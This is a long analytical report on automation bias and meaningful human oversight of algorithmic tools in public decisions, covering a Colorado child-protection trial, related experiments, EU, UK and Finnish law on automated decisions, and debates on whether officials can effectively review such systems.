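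Experiments on lay people can overstate the problem because participants lack officials' expertise. They can also understate it, because invented cases leave out conditions that could make officials rely on AI more, such as a backlog of cases and long experience with a system that is usually right. A participant in the Dutch experiments saw a single score, whereas an official may see thousands from the same system and find nearly all of them right. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc likewise warn that deference could grow as officials get used to systems that work well.

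Other conditions work in the opposite direction. Officials can often phone the claimant or ask a colleague, and they may remember the family from last year. They may also have to face the person they have decided against. Researchers have to study an office at work to see how officials use these other sources of information, because an experiment that gives them only a score and a paragraph of text cannot show it.

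### A risk score in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2026) studied child protection decisions in a large Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. When someone reports a family to child protective services there, a team of about five social workers usually meets the next weekday morning. The team has only minutes to decide whether to send an investigator, and it sends one for about 30% of reports.

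The county introduced a tool similar to the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, with the same 20-point scale. Each child's score shows how likely the agency is to place the child in foster care within two years. The score is based mostly on the family's past contact with the agency, not on the new allegation, and workers could look up nearly all of this information themselves. A child whose family has a long history with the agency may therefore score 20 even if the new report describes nothing that the law counts as abuse. The agency has to investigate reports of sexual abuse, but a child in such a report may score low if the family has no history. Before the trial, workers went through such examples so that they would not decide by the score alone.

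The trial covered 4,681 children. Researchers randomly divided families into a group whose scores workers could see and a control group whose scores stayed hidden, and each family stayed in its group if someone reported it again. At the meeting, the team first heard the full allegation. Then one worker, usually the supervisor, opened the score, and the team talked until everyone agreed. Teams didn't have to use the tool, but meeting notes show that they recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where it was available.

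Grimon and Mills then linked the children to statewide hospital records, which measure harm better than the agency's own records because the latter partly reflect its workers' decisions. They combined six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment, such as those for injuries or drug exposure, into one index of harm. Among children whose scores the workers could see, the index was 0.05 standard deviations lower than in the control group, about a ninth of the difference between children whom the agency placed in foster care and those it did not. Hospital admissions for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children.

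The result is encouraging but uncertain. If the tool had no effect, chance alone would produce a difference in the index at least this large about 5% of the time. The researchers chose the six kinds of visit before the trial, but not how to combine them. All six fell, but none significantly at the usual 5% level. Repeat reports and foster care placements did not change measurably. One check supports the finding. For 11% of the children in the group with visible scores, workers tried to open the score but the tool was unavailable, and these children fared about as well as the control group.

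The workers achieved this by choosing better which families to visit, not by obeying the score. They carried out no more investigations in total, and they did not investigate high-scoring children more often than before. The children they decided not to investigate later came to less harm than uninvestigated children in the control group. Investigators also found injuries on about 11% of the children they visited, up from 6%.

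Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of adding up a family's history and left them more time to consider what was new in the report. The notes fit this explanation. When teams had the score, they more often mentioned siblings or custody and used words such as "new" and "prior", though each increase was only about four percentage points. The benefits were also concentrated in complex cases, such as those with words like "unclear" in the notes. The number itself may have mattered little, and any reminder to think about the family's history may have helped.

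### When the workers and the score disagreed

Teams depart most clearly from the score when they choose not to investigate a child with a high one. In the control group, uninvestigated children with a score of 20 later had a harm index almost 0.6 standard deviations above average, so the teams had missed some children in real danger. When teams could see the score and still decided against an investigation, the figure was only 0.1. The researchers cannot rule out chance (p = 0.07), but workers who overrode a score of 20 usually seem to have had good reason.

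Some agencies require an investigation above a certain score, as Pittsburgh's has done. Grimon and Mills estimate that such a rule would have brought little benefit in Colorado, because workers who saw the scores were already finding most of the high-scoring children who needed help. The rule would also have meant many more investigations.

The law requires some investigations whatever the score, so researchers could not test the algorithm alone. Instead, they estimated what would have happened if the agency had investigated the 30% of children with the highest scores. Under assumptions that favour the algorithm, the children would have fared slightly worse than they did with workers who had the tool, but the difference is not statistically significant. Fairness is a stronger reason to keep the workers, because following the algorithm alone would have meant investigating more Hispanic and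 low-income children than workers did, with no apparent gain in safety.

Among children with below-average scores, workers who didn't see the scores were 60 percentage points more likely to investigate a Black child than another child. Workers who saw the scores investigated both groups at about the same rate. This is the opposite of what selective adherence would produce, since the workers accepted low scores that contradicted the apparent stereotype. But the sample included only 170 Black children, and some of the comparisons involved as few as 23.

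The trial also suggests that the tool roughly halved the differences in harm by ethnicity, sex and income, but these estimates are not statistically significant. Earlier versions of the paper reported a highly significant result, which Grimon and Mills corrected after tracing it to an error in how a statistical command handled the data.

It is unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. The Colorado workers decided in groups, knew what the score left out, and always had important information that the algorithm lacked. Grimon and Mills think these features helped, but every team in the trial had them, so the trial does not show what would happen without them. Conditions are very different for a caseworker who works alone through a long queue of claims with a score based on the whole file.

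Other studies of officials at work also find little blind obedience. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) summarises research on child welfare workers who knew the limits of their tools and overrode scores they thought were wrong. Some changed the information they entered until the tool gave a score they considered right. The records then show a worker who agreed with the system, which makes over-reliance harder to measure. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites studies in which recruiters, radiologists and judges used AI recommendations too little rather than too much.

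### Language models and case files

These findings concern scores and recommendations, and they may not hold for language models. Moon and colleagues worked with a large Canadian child welfare agency that feared it was keeping some families' cases open for too long. They used the language model Llama 3.1 and a program that sorts text by topic to analyse caseworkers' notes, to see whether the software could track a family's progress towards agreed goals. It could detect signs of progress or of a case going off course, which might help workers notice gaps. It failed to detect developments that take a social worker's judgement to recognise, which were the ones practitioners most wanted help with. The study did not measure how far caseworkers would rely on the software.

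Over-reliance on AI summaries would also be harder to detect. An official can accept or reject a score of 17 or a recommendation to refuse a claim, and a researcher can count how often she does each. A summary of a forty-page file gives her nothing to accept or reject. If it omits a landlord's letter on page 31 and the caseworker does not open the file, she makes an error of omission, and nothing unusual appears in the record. In Colorado, the score did not account for the allegation, so the workers had to consider it themselves. A summary may instead discourage officials from reading the file, because it seems to make reading it unnecessary.

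Writing with a chatbot may influence officials' views. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on AI risks by an international group of experts, describes an experiment in which people wrote with a chatbot's help. Both their texts and their own views shifted towards the opinions the chatbot suggested. An official who drafts an assessment this way could end up sincerely agreeing with it, so asking her whether it reflects her own view would not reveal the influence.

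### Explanations and warnings about bias

The evidence is contradictory on whether explaining an AI system's output reduces over-reliance by helping people see when the output is wrong. Ziadeh and Knoche found studies in which the same kind of explanation raised trust in one system and had no effect on trust in another. In one study, a description of a model's training data and known biases reduced automation bias, while other studies found no effect. Explanations also take effort to read, and people with too much to read may simply accept the output.

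*Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) tested a chart that showed how biased an AI system was and against which ethnic group. Forty-eight American volunteers with no relevant expertise decided whether to grant parole to invented prisoners based on real criminal records. They decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and the chart. The researchers made up both the recommendations and the charts, and the recommendations were right only half the time.

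The chart did not significantly reduce automation bias, measured as the share of cases in which people agreed with the AI. That share was 58.9% without the chart and 56.6% with it. Overall accuracy was about 60% in all three conditions. Participants found the version with the chart harder to use.

The title refers to a different result, the gap between a participant's accuracy for Black and for white prisoners. This gap averaged 26.6 percentage points when people decided alone, 16.7 with the AI and 11.1 with the chart. However, participants decided 8 cases alone, 16 with the AI and 32 with the chart, and chance produces larger gaps when there are fewer cases. The researchers report that a simulation before the study found no significant problem with the unequal numbers. But someone with no ethnic bias who is right 60% of the time would show an average gap of about 27 points over 8 cases,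 19 over 16 and 14 over 32. The measured gaps are no larger than these, so the study gives little reason to think that the chart made anyone fairer.

### Making people correct the output

Some offices let officials accept a recommendation with one click but require extra work to reject it. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested a simple version of this with 2,784 online workers. Participants checked ten greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly taken from company reports. Half only had to mark each figure as right or wrong. The other half also had to enter the correct value for any figure they marked as wrong.

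The extra work made people accept more wrong figures, and the International AI Safety Report cites the trial as evidence that effort discourages correction. But the extra work also made people reject fewer right figures. Accuracy was 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for age, attitudes and other characteristics. A rule that officials must give reasons only when they depart from a recommendation might have a similar effect. An agency would then have to decide whether it is worse to wrongly accept a recommendation or to wrongly reject one. If the system recommends stopping someone's benefit, wrongly agreeing may do much more harm than wrongly objecting.

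Beck and colleagues offered half of the participants a £0.75 bonus if they were among the most accurate 10%. The offer made no meaningful difference, perhaps because the bonus was so small. Participants who saw three wrong figures from the system at the start were about as accurate afterwards as those who saw three right ones.

The kind of mistake mattered far more. Participants caught 82% of figures with wrong digits and about 77% of those taken from the wrong row or year, but only 31% of mistakes they could spot only by understanding the rules on what counts as a company's emissions. An official who checks a summary for wrong dates and amounts may likewise miss that it uses the wrong legal test.

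People who were sceptical of AI found more of the mistakes and were more accurate overall, although they also rejected more correct figures. The researchers asked only some participants about these attitudes, a week before the task. Because the researchers did not change anyone's attitude, the trial does not show that teaching officials to be sceptical would make them more accurate.

### Deciding first and answering for the decision

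People might rely on AI more carefully if they knew someone would judge how they had used it. Almog tested part of this idea by hiring 450 American freelancers to sort images with AI recommendations. The freelancers answered first, then saw the recommendation and could change their answer. A personnel specialist would later help choose who got more work at double the pay. Some freelancers knew the specialist would see only their accuracy, while others knew the specialist would also see how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

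The second group switched in 26.2% of cases, compared with 30.5% in the first, and its accuracy was 76.4%, compared with 79.1%. Its members took a little longer over their first answers, but these were no more accurate, and they were no better at telling good recommendations from bad ones. Their overall accuracy was lower because they took less advice from a system that was usually worth following. It made no difference when Almog told them that the specialist already knew about their good record.

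Their worry was justified. Almog later asked some of the freelancers to rate others and gave them a financial incentive to pick the most accurate. The raters penalised someone slightly more for adopting three more AI recommendations than for giving one wrong answer.

The participants were freelancers sorting images, and no one asked them to give reasons. An official who has to justify each decision might look harder at the evidence. But if her manager sees only how often she agrees with the AI, she has a reason to disagree for show. The International AI Safety Report notes that automation bias seems to vary with accountability, but this does not mean that all scrutiny helps. Almog also mentions research in which judges changed their use of algorithmic recommendations under greater public scrutiny. Because that scrutiny came close to their re-election, the study cannot separate the effect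 of being watched from the effect of wanting to keep their jobs.

Another common proposal is that officials should form a view before they see the output. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Romeo and Conti which found that the most effective designs get people to check the output independently, and forming a view first could help them do that. But in both Almog's experiment and the aircraft experiment, everyone who received advice answered first, so neither compared them with people who saw the advice immediately. The Colorado teams heard the allegation before they opened the score, but that trial did not vary the order either. The medical experts and the cadets all answered before they saw the AI's answer, and some still switched from a right answer to a wrong one, so deciding first does not always prevent this mistake.

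## When an official has really made the decision

An official who signs a decision may have done no more than confirm what the software proposed. Laws on automated decisions therefore often depend on whether a person's involvement was "meaningful", a word that legislators have mostly left undefined. As a working definition, involvement is meaningful if the official has the competence, information and time to judge the case, and the authority to change the outcome. She needs all four, because even an expert with plenty of time can't meaningfully review a case if she can't see the file or change the result.

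### How a review fails

Suppose a system recommends the reduced amount in the housing benefit case, and an official must decide whether to approve it. The landlord's letter, which shows that the brother can soon return to his own flat, is on page 31 of the file.

An official can have the whole file, enough time and the power to change a benefit award, but still lack the competence to make the decision. For example, a temporary worker hired to clear a backlog might read a letter in the file without knowing that the office may waive the recommended reduction. She sees no reason to act on the letter, so she approves the recommendation. An official who knows benefit law but not the tool can fail in a similar way, for instance by taking a high risk score as evidence that two brothers share a household.

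An experienced colleague would recognise the letter's importance at once. But if her screen shows only the AI summary, which leaves the letter out, she will approve the recommendation too. Everything in the summary is correct, so even an hour of careful thought would not reveal the problem.

Now she has the full file, but it is one of 120 that she must finish in an eight-hour day. She has four minutes for each file, which gets her to about page 11, and reading a whole file takes fifteen. Reading all of them would take 30 hours. If she reads each file in full for as long as she can, she finishes 32 and approves the other 88 unread, although her name is on all 120.

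Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, put psychologists and computer scientists in a similar position. They had 20 minutes to check 82 test answers that a language model had graded, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer, but found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to concentrate on borderline cases or on the kinds of mistake they expected the model to make. An agency could likewise send its official only the 32 most doubtful files, but it would have to admit that software alone decided the other 88. It would also need a reliable way to pick the doubtful files, because one whose summary omits the awkward letter looks simple and may well end up among the 88.

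Finally, the official may read and understand the letter but be unable to change the outcome. Her only options are "approve" and "add a comment", and the reduced award goes out either way. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, call such choices "pseudo-options". Officials may also have formal authority to override a system but be discouraged from using it. Sterz and colleagues warn that officials who must file a report for each override may let a wrong output stand because they doubt they can explain the override well enough.

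People without a real choice may also stop seeing the result as theirs. *Don't blame me* (2026) found that, in an experiment involving a drone crash, participants who had no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash.

### Article 22 of the GDPR and the SCHUFA judgment

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. A public authority will usually need such a law to make these decisions by automated processing alone.

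Under 2018 guidance from European data protection authorities, an agency cannot avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions just by having someone click "approve" at the end. Oversight must be more than "a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the EU's Court of Justice held that an automated score can itself be the decision. The case is better known as SCHUFA, after a private German credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. When she asked for an explanation, SCHUFA gave her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it had used or their weights. It added that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

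Article 22 applies to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have serious enough effects. Nobody disputed that software had calculated the score, so the main issue was whether a score is a decision. The Court held that it is when the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court reasoned that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank could not explain it because it generally lacked the information. The Court also held that Article 22 prohibits such decisions in principle, even if the person concerned never invokes it.

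Suppose an outside company scores benefit claims and officials reject nearly every claim that scores above 15. After SCHUFA, the company's score would probably count as the decision, even though an official signs each rejection. The agency would then need a law that authorises the scoring and lets claimants obtain human intervention, give their view and challenge the result. The score would not count as the decision if officials used it only to choose whom to ask for bank statements, because that affects a claimant much less. But if they also withheld the claimant's rent money in the meantime, the effect might be serious enough for the score to count.

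The Court's judgment set no percentage above which reliance becomes strong, and, as Verfassungsblog (2023) notes, it relied on the German court's description of how banks behave. The case also involved a score that one organisation calculated and another used. If a single agency does both, the claimant has one body to ask, so the gap that worried the Court is smaller. A court could still find that the official's decision was automated because she contributed nothing to it.

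### The test in the UK

The UK kept Article 22 when it left the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it with Articles 22A to 22D. Erskine-Fox writes in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* that these took effect on 5 February 2026 and do not apply to earlier decisions.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling, which means the automated evaluation of someone's personal characteristics. The Act doesn't define "meaningful" or mention competence, information, time or authority. With Parliament's approval, ministers can make regulations specifying cases in which involvement does or does not count as meaningful.

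*Automated individual decision-making* (2018), the part of the Data Protection Act that covers the police and other law enforcement bodies, now contains the same test but counts only adverse effects. The 2025 Act has a weaker test for the intelligence services, treating a decision as automated only if the process gives no person an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An intelligence officer with four minutes per file would pass this test because she has an opportunity to reject each recommendation, but an official with the same workload should fail the general test.

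The consequences of failing have changed too. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* quotes the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, describing the reform as a move from a prohibition with exceptions to "a right of challenge with safeguards". An agency may now generally let software decide alone if it tells people about the decision and allows them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as data about health or ethnicity. In the UK, a review that isn't meaningful therefore usually no longer makes a decision unlawful under these articles, but an agency that wrongly treats the review as meaningful may fail to offer the claimant the required safeguards.

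In March 2026 the ICO opened a consultation on new guidance, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), which uses the Act's test and is meant to inform a later statutory code. The ICO's draft *ADM impact assessment* (2026) reports evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently. According to Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*, employers must ensure that a person can influence a recruitment decision before it takes effect and has the authority to change it. LOTI's *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on automated decisions in the UK, adds that review should be "timely, meaningful, and competent". These sources cover authority and competence reasonably well, but a review can be timely without being long enough, for example if an official reviews a file on the day it arrives but has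 only four minutes for it.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 22 does not apply if an official really makes the decision, however bad the software's advice is. But Article 14 of the EU AI Act also covers systems that only support decisions, if they are in the Act's "high-risk" class, which includes tools for assessing eligibility for public benefits. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

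Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use, in order to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and cannot do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, especially with systems that give officials and other decision-makers information or recommendations.

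Statutes rarely name a psychological bias, and the duty attached to this one is modest. A provider could perhaps meet it with a good manual and an on-screen warning, but people who are aware of a bias may still have it. Sterz and colleagues also ask why the article singles out automation bias when exhaustion, low motivation and other biases can ruin a review too. They point out that the article requires overseers to understand the system's output but doesn't mention the input. An official might interpret a risk score correctly and not know that it was based on an out-of-date address.

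*Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on providers and does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, the company that sells a tool does not decide how many files an official gets, so an agency could buy a fully compliant system and still hand her 120 files a day. Article 26 requires the agency to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A court might decide that support includes enough time, but the article does not mention time.

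### Green's argument against human oversight

All these rules assume that a suitable person, properly supported, can catch a system's mistakes. Green (2022) disputes this in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents, court cases and manuals from around the world. Twenty restrict solely automated decisions, fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion, and seven require human input to be meaningful.

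He begins by noting that these policies let governments use algorithms in serious decisions if a person oversees them. This protects the public only if the overseer can usually tell wrong outputs from right ones and correct the wrong ones.

Green's central premise is that people cannot do this reliably. Besides studies of automation bias, he cites research in which people overrode algorithms mostly in the wrong cases, and London police who judged facial recognition matches correct three times as often as they were. Training and instructions to verify the output reduce over-reliance but do not remove it, and explanations can make people trust wrong recommendations more. He also argues that an agency typically adopts a system because it predicts better than the staff do, and then asks the same staff to find its mistakes, which can be harder than making the original prediction.

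If the premise is right, the policies give the public a false sense of security and make it easier for agencies to adopt poor systems. Green's main example is *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider COMPAS, a tool that predicts reoffending, when sentencing defendants. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning about the tool's weaknesses and relied on judges to use their discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that a score is useless if it is never allowed to change a sentence, and that if it is allowed to, it must itself be sound because judges' discretion will not reliably correct it.

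He adds that oversight policies shift responsibility from the leaders who choose a system to the front-line staff who confirm its outputs. An agency can then promote a system's merits but play down its role when criticized. Austria's employment service praised its algorithm for job seekers as objective and precise, but when critics objected, it described the algorithm as merely a "second opinion" for staff to review.

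Part of the argument does not depend on the evidence about human error. Even a perfect overseer would only make sure that a system does accurately what it was built to do. If the system is unjust when it works well, as Green believes of police facial recognition, good oversight makes the system harder to get rid of.

### Making agencies justify a system first

Green proposes that an agency should have to justify a system in writing before using it for high-stakes decisions, and that the public or an elected body should have to approve the justification. He does not want to remove the overseers or ban all government algorithms.

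The agency would first show that the use should not be banned outright. It would then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is, judging trustworthiness by rigorous tests for the task and by access to the algorithm's code and training data. If the decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, the agency can rely mostly on software. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In the remaining cases, people should decide alone unless good research shows that the algorithm improves their decisions.

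By this standard, the agency could probably automate the calculation of housing benefit from a claimant's wages and rent. It should be much more cautious about letting software advise on the waiver, which needs discretion.

If the agency wants officials and software to work together, it would also have to test the combination. Green suggests testing it first with lay volunteers, then with officials in a laboratory. He also suggests monitoring it after launch, for example by checking whether officials override the system more often for one ethnic group. For the approval stage, he points to Cambridge, Massachusetts, where city departments must publish a report on any surveillance technology and get the city council's consent before using it.

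The proposal has drawbacks. A slow approval process also delays good systems, which harms claimants if officials make more mistakes without them. Laboratory tests are an imperfect guide to how officials will use a system in a busy office, and a city council may lack the expertise to judge a technical report. But before anyone loses a benefit, the people who choose the system and set the caseload would have to consider whether officials can really oversee it.

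### Whether oversight can work

Green's central premise is too sweeping if it means that people can never oversee an algorithm well. In the Colorado child protection trial, workers who overrode a high score usually seem to have had good reason. Green himself cites a study in which staff using the Allegheny tool overrode many of its errors. The evidence better supports the weaker premise that an agency may not assume its staff can catch a system's mistakes. His proposal needs only this weaker premise, since it requires the agency to provide proof.

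His claim that oversight policies legitimise bad systems is harder to test. He shows that courts and agencies defended controversial tools by pointing to human discretion, but not that they would have given up the tools without that defence.

Sterz and colleagues reply to critics such as Green by specifying when oversight works. In their account, a person oversees a system effectively if she has the power to influence the system or its effects, knows enough about the situation, controls her own actions, and intends to do the job properly. They argue that someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the outcome.

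This account overlaps with the test of competence, information, time and authority, but it also covers an official who has all of these and doesn't care. She could read the landlord's letter, understand it and still approve the reduced award because her office rewards her for closing cases. Sterz and colleagues describe a similar role conflict in recruitment, where a manager must prevent unfairness but also invite only the strongest candidates. They also note that a tired or bored person may lose the self-control that oversight requires, so an official with fifteen minutes for every file could still be unable to concentrate on the thirtieth.

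The conditions help explain why a review fails, but they don't show that agencies commonly meet them. They are also vague. An overseer must have "sufficient" knowledge and "fitting" intentions, and Sterz and colleagues leave open how much effectiveness is enough. Green could accept their whole account and still ask agencies to prove that their officials meet the conditions.

Another reply is that oversight need not depend on one person. In democracies, courts, auditors and voters check officials because some will be incompetent or dishonest. An agency could likewise have one official decide with the system's help, a second review a sample of decisions afterwards, and an outside body examine the work of both. On a smaller scale, the AI Act generally bars deployers from acting on a match from a remote biometric identification system, such as face recognition, until at least two competent people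 have separately confirmed it.

Extra reviewers help only if they don't all make the same mistakes. If each of two reviewers independently misses 30% of errors, only 9% get past both. But if both rely on a summary that omits the landlord's letter, the second review won't catch the omission. Each may also take less care because the other is there. The second reviewer should therefore work from the original file and, in at least some cases, decide without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision.

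The weakness of outside auditors is that they may go easy on an agency that can rehire them. Rotating auditors regularly reduces this risk, but each new auditor has to learn the system from scratch. Checks by several institutions can also correct errors in a system's design, which an official cannot. If the designer defined "household" badly, an official can at best help the claimants whose files she reads, while a court or auditor can make the agency change the definition.

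### An official who reads the file and always agrees

Suppose the agency cuts the official's workload from 120 files a day to 32. She now reads every page, has the training and authority to depart from the AI's recommendations, and agrees with them every time. The law needs a test for whether she is making the decisions herself or merely approving the AI's recommendations.

Some regulators have treated constant agreement as a sign that a decision is really automated. Green criticises this approach because an agency should fix or abandon a system that officials must often overrule. A minimum override rate would be worse, since an official could meet it by rejecting correct recommendations. SCHUFA should not lead to such a rule, because the Court was concerned with lenders who relied on a score. An official can agree with a system without relying on it when both have assessed the same facts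 correctly.

However, constant agreement over a long period can show that an official is missing errors. Suppose independent checks show that the system is wrong in 1% of cases. If errors occur independently, there is a 72% chance that none of the official's 32 files on a single day contains an error, so complete agreement that day proves little. In a month of 20 working days she reads 640 files, which should contain about six errors, and the chance that they contain none is about one in 600. If she agreed every time that month, she almost certainly missed an error. If the system is wrong in only 0.1% of cases, the chance of an error-free month is 53%, so her complete agreement may be justified.

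The agency can test whether an official is really deciding by adding a few files in which it knows the recommendation is wrong. It can also ask her to decide some cases before she sees the output, and compare her reasons with the evidence in the file. If she finds the planted errors and her reasons refer to facts that the summary left out, she is deciding, even if she has never overruled the system in a real case. If she misses the errors, she has read the files without reviewing the recommendations.

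The law should treat a decision as the official's own if she would have noticed evidence against the AI's recommendation and could have acted on it. If she has agreed with the AI many times in a row, that alone should not show that she didn't decide, but the agency should have to prove that her review works, because it holds the records and sets her workload. If it can't, the claimant should have the rights that come with an automated decision. The official may have done nothing wrong, since even a conscientious person can fail at a task the agency has designed badly.

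Where the law gives the official discretion, she must consider the waiver even when the calculation is correct and she agrees with it. If the facts raise the question of a waiver, as the fire does in the brother's case, her reasons should show that she considered it.

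## Who answers personally when a machine contributed to the decision

Suppose the caseworker approves the reduced housing benefit because the AI summary omitted the landlord's letter, and the man falls behind on his rent. He can ask the agency to correct the decision or a court to annul it, and the agency may have to compensate him. In many countries the law offers little beyond this for holding the caseworker personally responsible. In Finland, the constitution also gives the man a right to seek her punishment.

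Finnish lawyers call this personal responsibility *virkavastuu*, or official accountability. Because it falls on individuals, Finland has had to work out in unusual detail who is responsible when software takes over their work. A 2024 report for the Nordic Council of Ministers describes Finland as far advanced on liability for automated decisions and suggests that its neighbours could learn from it.

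### Section 118 of the Finnish constitution

Under Section 118, an official is responsible for the lawfulness of her official acts, and a board member is responsible for any decision she supported. Some cases have a rapporteur, an official who prepares the case and proposes an outcome to whoever decides it. The rapporteur shares responsibility for the result unless she records a dissenting opinion. Anyone who suffers a loss or a violation of their rights through an official's unlawful act or omission may demand that a court punish the official. They may also claim damages from the public body or the official, under conditions set by ordinary law.

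The man's request alone could not get the caseworker convicted. A court would have to find that she had committed an offence, and Finland's Criminal Code punishes breaches of official duty, whether intentional or negligent, only if they are more than petty. Such cases are rare, so the provision probably matters more as a warning to officials. It also gives them a good reason to refuse an unlawful order.

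If software issues the decision alone, Section 118 applies to almost nobody. No official acted in the man's case, no board voted and no rapporteur proposed an outcome. He may be able to prove that the decision was unlawful, but he can't identify a person who acted unlawfully in making it. A designer did define "household", but did so years earlier and for every claimant. Only the agency's liability for damages clearly remains.

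### Two failed bills and the tax decisions

In Finland, which has no constitutional court, parliament's Constitutional Law Committee (Perustuslakivaliokunta) hears legal experts and examines whether bills are compatible with the constitution. The committee's *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 62/2018 vp* (2018), an early opinion on full automation, concerned a bill on the Finnish Immigration Service. The opinion belongs to the 2018 parliamentary session but is dated 14 February 2019, and some English-language literature wrongly numbers it 68.

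The bill would have let the Immigration Service decide cases by software alone unless there was a special reason not to, such as the interests of a child. The government argued that automation would minimise human error and that software could not misuse discretion, because it could not skip a rule. It also argued that Section 118 already made the experts who wrote the rules and had the power to change them accountable, because they were officials. The Constitutional Law Committee replied that such "indirect" accountability for a decision was not enough.

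The bill lapsed at the 2019 election. The next version made the agency's director general alone responsible for the automated procedure and for every decision it produced. The committee called this arrangement "apparent and artificial" in *Valiokunnan lausunto PeVL 7/2019 vp* (Perustuslakivaliokunta, 2019). The director general ran the whole agency and had no direct control over individual decisions, so it was unclear which official acts a court could judge. Naming only the director general also implied, contrary to Section 118, that nobody else could be accountable.

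The Constitutional Law Committee did not object to the aims of automation. It held that software should not make decisions that need wide discretion, that authorities must supervise automated procedures closely, and that it must ultimately be possible to hold officials responsible for their own acts. It told the government to stop proposing separate rules for single agencies and to examine whether general legislation was needed.

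In November 2019 the Deputy Ombudsman, who monitors whether authorities obey the law, reached similar conclusions about a system already in use. Hirvonen (2022), in *Regulating Automated Decision-Making in the Public Sector*, traces her inquiry to taxpayers' complaints about incorrect decisions. The Tax Administration had introduced full automation by internal decision, without a precise basis in law. The Deputy Ombudsman criticised the reasons it gave taxpayers for its decisions, and found it unclear how the software took account of additional information it had requested from them.

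The Finnish Tax Administration's internal rules assigned responsibility to a "process owner", an official in charge of planning and developing a procedure for the whole country. The Deputy Ombudsman found these rules too general to show what the process owner could be criminally liable for. Finland's constitution requires the law to define offences precisely enough for people to foresee what is punishable, and nobody can tell from a general role in running a tax procedure which act or omission would be a crime.

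### The legislation of 2023

A working group under the Ministry of Justice then drafted general rules and set them out in its report (Vainio, Hämäläinen and colleagues, 2022). The Constitutional Law Committee examined the government's bill, and parliament then passed an amended version in spring 2023, which took effect that May. A new chapter in the Administrative Procedure Act determines which cases software may decide. Another new chapter in the Act on Information Management in Public Administration governs how an authority builds, introduces and runs the system. *ADM in Public Administration in Finland and Hungary* (Mäntylä, Barta and Karjalainen, 2025) explains both chapters and the reasoning behind them.

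Before automating housing benefit, an agency must establish that the decision needs no case-by-case consideration, or that an official has already done that part. Calculating the amount from wages and rent could be automated, but deciding on the waiver could not. A caseworker could decide whether the brothers share a household and whether to waive the reduction, and the software could then calculate the award and issue the letter. In practice the boundary is less clear because, as Mäntylä and colleagues point out, it can be hard to tell whether a legal term allows discretion.

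The law also requires people to write all the rules in advance, which excludes machine-learned systems from full automation, however accurate they are. An auditor can look up the definition of "household" in a pre-written rule and ask who chose it, but a learned model may contain no such definition.

The agency must document the rules clearly and completely enough to prove that they are lawful, and show how it has made sure that they do not discriminate. It must also record who prepares the system, who decides on it and who controls its quality. This is partly to protect the officials, who need to know which legal duties are theirs. Hirvonen notes that the bill would have required the documents to name the person responsible for testing. Parliament made the final duties slightly less detailed but kept the principle.

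After testing, the agency must make a formal decision to put the system into use. The Legal Register Centre's *Automated decision-making* describes how one Finnish authority makes a separate decision of this kind for each type of matter it automates, stating the grounds for automation and the laws that apply. Any case that does not meet the conditions goes to a person.

Once the system is running, the agency must still check the quality of the results, deal with errors and control changes to the rules. If the test for a shared household flags people whose home has burned down, someone has a legal duty to respond, and the records should identify that person.

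The agency must tell the man that software decided his case and let him request a correction free of charge. A person must handle that request, apart from narrow exceptions in areas such as tax. Without this rule, the software might apply the same faulty definition to the request and repeat the mistake.

Many people who develop and maintain public information systems are ordinary public employees rather than civil servants, so the law gives them the same criminal liability as civil servants when they do this work. The provision does not by itself cover a programmer who works for an outside supplier.

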